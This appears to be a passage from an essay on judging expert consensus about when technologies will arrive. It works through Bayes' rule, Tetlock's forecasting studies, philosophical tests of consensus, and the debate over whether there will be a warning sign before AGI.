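5. Nobody keeps score, so nobody finds out whose forecasts to trust.

If all five are true, an informal consensus judgement is a poor forecast. That is a reason to ignore it, but it doesn't make the opposite forecast any more likely to be right.

### Who gets heard

A biased sample misleads people most when a field is divided. Suppose dissenters speak in public ten times as often as everyone else. If 3 experts in 100 dissent, they make 30 of every 127 statements, or 24%, and a listener can still tell which side has the majority. If 40 in 100 dissent, they make 400 of every 460 statements, or 87%, and the listener mistakes them for the majority.

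Well-tested science usually has few dissenters, so even a careless listener tends to get the right impression of what scientists think. Experts are much more evenly divided about when a technology will arrive, so a careless listener can more easily get the wrong impression. Listeners who know which way the opinions they hear are biased can correct for it, for instance by discounting what founders tell reporters, but they rarely know how large the correction should be.

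### Ten voices and one source

Bayes' rule shows how much an expert's opinion should change a forecast, and how much harm it does to count one opinion several times. Start at even odds that a technology will arrive within ten years. Suppose an expert would express doubt 80% of the time if it won't arrive and 40% of the time if it will. The rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing doubt if it arrives / chance of hearing doubt if it doesn't)

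One doubtful expert therefore multiplies the starting odds of 1 by 0.4 / 0.8, which gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%. Ten doubtful experts who reached their views independently each halve the odds, which leaves 0.5¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten read the same report and repeat it, the listener has heard one opinion, and the probability is still 33%.

| What the ten doubters are | Chance that the technology arrives |
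|---|---|
| Ten people repeating one source | 33% |
| Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 | About 13% |
| Ten independent experts | 0.1% |

(The middle row uses the earlier formula for correlated errors, by which these ten count as about 2.7 independent experts. It is only a rough guide, because the formula was meant for averages of numerical estimates.)

A regulator who thinks a technology has a 0.1% chance of arriving will make no preparations, while one who thinks the chance is 33% probably will. If the technology arrives, the Brier scores of the two forecasts are 0.998 and 0.45.

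The factor of two matters as much as the number of experts. If experts in a cautious field would express doubt 90% of the time when a technology isn't coming and 80% of the time when it is, one doubter lowers the forecast only from 50% to 47%. In the original example, experts who expect the technology are three times as common when it is coming (60% against 20%), so hearing from one raises the forecast from 50% to 75% and is stronger evidence than hearing from a doubter. Hearing from a founder who would be hopeful either way shouldn't change the forecast.

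Miller discusses a test by the philosopher Alvin Goldman that follows the same reasoning. A second person's agreement counts only to the extent that they are more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's followers therefore add no support to the guru's opinion, but a colleague who checks an argument before agreeing with it adds some.

Miller objects that independence is not always a virtue. Scientists divide up work, rely on each other's results and argue about them, and their joint conclusion can deserve more trust than the conclusions of people working alone. This objection is good where there are results to check. People discussing a forecast for 2045 have less to check and are more likely to imitate each other. Some studies find that group discussion leads people to the truth, while others find that it pushes them to extremes.

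### Claims that need no date

Some claims about technology don't need a date. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. The claim that such a machine will never work applies to every date and implies a probability close to zero, so a patent examiner or an investor needs no further detail.

The Academy was right to reject perpetual motion, though its evidence was weaker than ours. Physicists had not yet worked out the law of conservation of energy, so the Academy relied on mechanics and a long record of failed attempts. Computer scientists had a similar record behind their belief that 3SUM was hard, and a new method overturned that belief. The case against perpetual motion became much stronger in the 1840s, when physicists established conservation of energy, which rules out even designs nobody has thought of yet.

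The physicists who rejected cold fusion in 1989 also had a direct way to check the claim. By the known reactions, fusing heavy hydrogen fast enough to produce one watt of heat releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second, which would kill a person standing beside the jar within an hour or so. The chemists who reported fusion were unharmed, which was evidence against their claim. The physicists concluded only that this experiment had not produced fusion. If they had said that fusion at room temperature was impossible, they would have been wrong, because physicists had been achieving it since the 1950s with short-lived particles called muons, though at a large loss of energy.

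Successful dissenters are easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, which weakens the common defense of unpopular ideas that experts also laughed at the Wright brothers. Miller writes that for each Galileo there were hundreds of misguided contrarians whom nobody remembers. Suppose that 1 in 100 dissenters turns out to be right, and that people remember all of those but only 1 in 100 of the rest. Out of 10,000 dissenters, they will remember 100 who were right and 99 who were wrong, so about half of the dissenters they remember will have been right, compared with 1% of all dissenters.

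The objection that scientific consensus is usually right is strong, and anyone who uses the five premises to dismiss vaccines or climate science is misusing them. The objection is weaker for a forecast of when a technology will arrive, because nobody can test a predicted date until it comes.

### Possible and impossible

Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer who proposed communications satellites in 1945, offered a rule about such claims in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). When a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he wrote, the scientist is almost certainly right, but one who says that something is impossible is very probably wrong. (In physics, he added, "elderly" meant over thirty.)

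Clarke's first law is funny, but there is a serious asymmetry behind it. A technology is possible if one route to it works, and impossible only if every route fails. Suppose there are five designs for a reactor, each with an independent 10% chance of working. An engineer who examines them one at a time will correctly expect each to fail. The chance that at least one works is still

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

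An expert who rightly doubts each design can therefore still be wrong to doubt the technology. Rutherford made much the same mistake about atomic power. He was right about proton beams, but neutrons turned out to work. The difference between the technology's chance of success and that of a single design shrinks when the designs share an obstacle. If all five need a wall material that doesn't exist, they will probably fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls back towards the 10% for a single design. The difference disappears when a law of physics rules out every route to the technology.

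Clarke's law is of limited use to planners because it concerns whether something is possible, not when it will happen. Someone who says only that a thing is possible can hardly be proved wrong, because they have given no date. Bhabha was right that controlled fusion was possible, but it took far longer than the two decades he forecast. Isaac Asimov suggested a correction to the law in 1977, which was that if the public fervently takes up an idea after elderly scientists have denounced it, the scientists are probably right.

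### Knowing a field and forecasting it

The best-known evidence that expertise and forecasting are different skills comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Tetlock's own summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he ran small tournaments between 1984 and 2003 in which 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. Their political views ranged from Marxist to libertarian.

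*Expert Political Judgment* describes a study in which experts divided ten points among three outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Some accounts give 82,361 forecasts, probably because they count each outcome separately. Tetlock compared the experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts, which would give each outcome a third of the points.

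Overconfident experts can easily score worse than the chimpanzee, which gives all three outcomes equal probability. Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, so the chimpanzee gets 0.67 on every question. An expert who always gives 70% to a favourite, 20% to the runner-up and 10% to the outsider scores 0.14 when the favourite wins. When it doesn't, the expert scores about 1.24 on average, if the other two win equally often. The expert therefore beats the chimpanzee only if the favourite wins more than 52% of the time.

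The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Menand reported in *Everybody's an Expert*, a review for the *New Yorker*, that specialists were not significantly more reliable than other people about the region they studied. Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who explained events by one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who combined many small ones, and worse than random guessing.

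Some knowledge clearly helps forecasters, but the gains from more of it run out quickly. According to a summary of the book by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, experts did better than undergraduates but only about as well as well-informed amateurs.

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the best objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), within months of the book's publication. He argued that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions, not ones on which experts have reached a solid consensus. The study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but it doesn't undermine their core findings. Caplan expected cranks to misuse the study to demand equal time. One reader added that people mostly want forecasts of things that are hard to predict.

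Both points are right, and both make the study more relevant to technology forecasts. The date of the first fusion plant, for example, is a controversial question that people want answered because it is hard. Still, Tetlock's questions were about politics, where experts get little practice with repeated trials, and engineers may do better on quantities they measure every year. The evidence so far suggests that experts and superforecasters forecast AI about equally well. One reason research experience may not help much, according to 80,000 Hours, is that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without thinking about trends across the field.

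Well-informed people can also be more accurate than a careful survey. The researchers whom Grace's team surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, although OpenAI's Codex, released in 2021, could arguably do it already. In 2023 they still expected it only in 2025. A programmer who had spent an afternoon with Codex already had a more accurate impression than the median expert. 80,000 Hours also judges that the leaders of AI companies, who see new systems first, have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic.

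But fast impressions can be wrong, as when commentators decided in November 2024 that AI had hit a wall. Unlike the programmer, who had used an existing product, they were relying on second-hand reports.

### Keeping score

Famous experts have little reason to let anyone score their forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, ask readers to imagine a well-known pundit entering a forecasting tournament against ordinary people. Everyone expects the pundit to win, so the pundit would gain nothing by winning and would have a good chance of losing.

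Experts also can't rely on memory to learn from their mistakes. Menand reports that Tetlock's experts routinely misremembered the probability they had given an event once they knew how it turned out. Reputation isn't a reliable guide to accuracy either. In Tetlock's data, the forecasters who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident. Cooke writes in Resources, an environmental-economics institute's magazine, that good forecasting isn't associated with citations or status.

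Forecasting websites, tournaments and structured panels now record forecasts and check them against outcomes. The results show another weakness in the argument. Surveyed experts answered precise questions with dates about wind power, the COVID-19 vaccine and AI benchmarks, and their forecasts were badly wrong. Correcting every fault in the premises would therefore not be enough to produce an accurate forecast.

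Weighting experts by their performance reduces the worst errors. Averaging experts' best guesses missed by more than twice the true value on 112 of Cooke's 580 calibration questions, and performance weighting reduced that to 48. That is still about one prediction in twelve, and Cooke concedes that the method is not a complete solution.

The more modest case for structured forecasts is that people can correct them. Anyone can look up what the wind specialists expected in 2015, see that their ranges were too narrow, and widen the next set. An informal impression such as "experts used to think wind would stay expensive" can't be corrected this way because it gives no range to check against the outcome.

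### When agreement indicates knowledge

Philosophers have tried to say which agreements deserve trust when an outsider can't judge the evidence. Aviezer Tucker (2003), in *The Epistemic Significance of Consensus*, starts from the idea that a consensus is an event that needs an explanation. People may agree because they know something, or because of fear, self-interest, shared prejudice or coincidence. Agreement indicates knowledge if knowledge explains it much better than the alternatives do. Tucker argues that this is likely when a consensus meets three conditions:

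- Nobody forced people into it. Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity risked the labour camps, so their agreement with it was worth nothing as evidence.
- The people who agree have nothing else in common that would explain their agreement.
- The group is large.

Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's later book on why variety among those who agree matters. Those who accept evolution include atheists and believers of many faiths, while creationists are nearly all biblical fundamentalists, so a shared bias explains creationism much better than it explains acceptance of evolution. Tucker also warns about small groups, where four scientists who agree may turn out to be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a colleague who needs her vote for tenure.

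Agreement among varied groups should be better evidence for a claim than agreement among similar ones. If ten groups have independent biases, each equally likely to favour or oppose the claim, the chance that all ten biases favour it is 1 in 1,024. Knowledge would then explain their agreement far better than bias would.

Miller replies that biases can't be counted on to cancel out as coin tosses do. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An eminent researcher had published an apparent refutation of the theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from one course of antibiotics. These pressures were largely unrelated, but all favoured the wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed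 the bacteria to make his case, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel Prize for discovering their role in ulcers.

Tucker could answer that this was not a true consensus, because a few researchers always dissented. Miller thinks unanimity is the wrong standard. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, for good reasons or bad, all 100 will accept it only 0.6% of the time, but more than 90 will do so about 97% of the time. Bias can therefore easily produce the wide agreement that people ordinarily call a consensus, even though it rarely produces unanimity.

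Under Miller's own test, described in the opening section, the experts should share standards and terms, several kinds of evidence should point the same way, and the group should be socially diverse. Miller illustrates the need for shared terms with the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, where participants were able to sign a common document partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" could be read in different ways. To show why diversity matters even when the evidence looks good, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by many studies of different kinds. If tobacco companies turned out to have paid for all of the studies, that would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

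A commenter on Godfrey's post objected that if a group with a stake in the answer controls a field, outsiders can't learn the truth by looking at who agrees and should examine the evidence instead. That is good advice for people who can evaluate the evidence, but most people can't do so in most fields.

A claim about what is physically possible can pass these tests. Physicists of every nationality, with and without fusion grants, accept that fusing hydrogen releases energy, and their evidence comes from stars, bombs and laboratories. The claim that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2045 does much worse on them. Experts may mean different things by "commercial plant". Only a few dozen people may understand the leading design, many of them colleagues at one company with a stake in its success. Their cost estimates may all start from the same model.

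I think expert agreement cannot justify a forecast for a distant date, because it cannot rest on knowledge that nobody could yet have. Nobody knows today what governments will spend on fusion in 2035 or what competing power will cost, so if experts agree on 2045 for fusion, they must be agreeing for some other reason, such as an official plan, a trend they have all extended or a date that sounds respectable. Agreement about the near future is more likely to reflect knowledge. The RAND panel of 1964 forecast global satellite communications almost exactly, because engineers were already building the satellites.

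A change in expert opinion can also be better evidence than the opinion itself. 80,000 Hours compared AGI forecasts from five groups with different interests and skills, and all five had moved their dates earlier since about 2020. Hype could explain this among company leaders, but is unlikely to explain it among superforecasters. However, the groups still disagreed by two decades about the date, and the average date forecast on Metaculus was two years later in February 2026 than it had been a year before.

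### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes the most developed argument that experts will not agree in time. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10% of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

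Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, the same mechanism that kept Princeton students quiet about drinking. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, and so everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm solves this because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Some people propose to start work on AI safety once AGI is clearly close. Yudkowsky gives five reasons against waiting:

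1. Distance is no reason to do nothing. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If we knew that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today.
2. Even the people about to succeed often think success is decades away, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901.
3. The date depends on what the best-informed project knows, so an average researcher's sense of how far away it is carries little weight.
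4. Researchers judge difficulty by today's tools. In 2017, Yudkowsky estimated, one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.
5. Most confident statements that AGI is far away, or near, don't come from any model of how AI will progress.

Yudkowsky concludes that no development short of AGI itself will convince everyone that AGI is close, and that people who wait for such a sign will act too late.

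The evidence for the fifth reason is a story about a conference panel whose famous members had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. The best programs were then scoring 50 or 60%.

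The silence suggests that the panel had not worked out its confident view in detail. But as far as I can tell, the predictions from the two who answered both held for the two years, though a program reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019, soon after the deadline. Experts became more cautious when they had to name a task and a date, and their cautious predictions were correct.

The claim that experts often say "decades" just before a breakthrough is based on technologies that arrived, and Yudkowsky accepts that people also said it when the technology really was decades away. A commenter on his essay pointed out that such forecasts may not be mistakes. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect 20 more rolls at the start and also just before the 1 appears. If a breakthrough likewise has a constant 1-in-20 chance of arriving each year, "about twenty years" is the best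 forecast anyone can make until it happens, and that forecast gives no warning that the breakthrough is near.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky argues that experts would express doubt about equally often whether or not the technology was close, so their doubt should barely change a forecast. Another commenter, Sarah Constantin, replied that seeing no sign of AGI is still weak evidence that it isn't here. Both can be true, since weak evidence might move a forecast only from 50% to 47%.

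A small chance of something happening can also be a good reason to act. Yudkowsky cites Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, less than four years before he produced one. Leo Szilard, who had been urging colleagues to take the danger seriously, recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

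Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, agreed with about half of the essay but disputed its idea of a fire alarm. Grace (2021) points out that real fire alarms don't reliably free people from embarrassment. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm sounded. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all from the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She thinks alarms work mostly because they wake people who are asleep, they are too loud to sit through, and in a school or an office somebody in authority insists that everyone leave.

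If even fires lack that kind of alarm, its absence for AGI is less worrying. Grace suggests instead that people respond to danger more slowly when others are watching, but do respond. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer grew this way, from a few scientists to an official American report in 1976 and then to bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about early genetic engineering did too. Grace also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment were the biased ones, since there was no fire, and three people who see no danger may reasonably reassure one another.

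Events since 2017 give both Yudkowsky and Grace some support. Yudkowsky expected opinion to change little until very near the end, but the dates forecast in surveys of AI researchers moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, which looks like Grace's gradual build-up. In Yudkowsky's favor, no single achievement has settled the matter. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, passing a Turing test and creating art as feats that people once took for signs that AGI was imminent, and AI managed all of them without convincing everyone. After AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel still expected AGI in 2050, if it came at all.

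Grace's examples are also limited because ozone damage built up over decades, which left time for a slow discussion. Concern that takes fifteen years to grow would come too late for a technology that arrives in five.

Grace's remedies apply to forecasting as well as to fear. People speak more freely in small groups than in an auditorium, so an organiser can have them discuss a question in pairs before anyone speaks to the room. People can also commit in advance to a trigger, such as a particular test score, that would change their minds. If no alarm exists, somebody can build one by choosing a measurable threshold early and getting agreement on what to do when AI crosses it. That would supply the date, the probability and the resolution criteria that informal consensus usually lacks.

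### Questions to ask of a claimed consensus

A reader who meets the sentence "experts agree that this technology is decades away" can ask:

1. Which experts, and how does the speaker know what they think? A survey, a literature count and two conversations deserve different weights.
2. What exactly do they agree on: feasibility, timing, cost or adoption?
3. By what date, and with what probability? If the speaker can't say, the listener should not supply a number and then attribute it to the experts.
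4. How many separate sources of evidence are there? Ten people who read one report are one source.
5. Would these experts have said the same if the technology were close? If so, their doubt is hardly evidence.
6. Do they doubt one method or every method? Only a reason that covers every method supports "impossible".
7. What else do the people who agree have in common, and what do the dissenters have in common? An employer, a funder or a teacher may explain the agreement better than knowledge does.
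8. Have these people made similar forecasts before, and did anybody score them?
9. How old is the opinion? A survey published this year may contain answers from two years ago.
10. How likely would the technology have to be before the decision changed? A planner who would act on a 10% chance doesn't need to know whether the experts' true figure is 20% or 40%.
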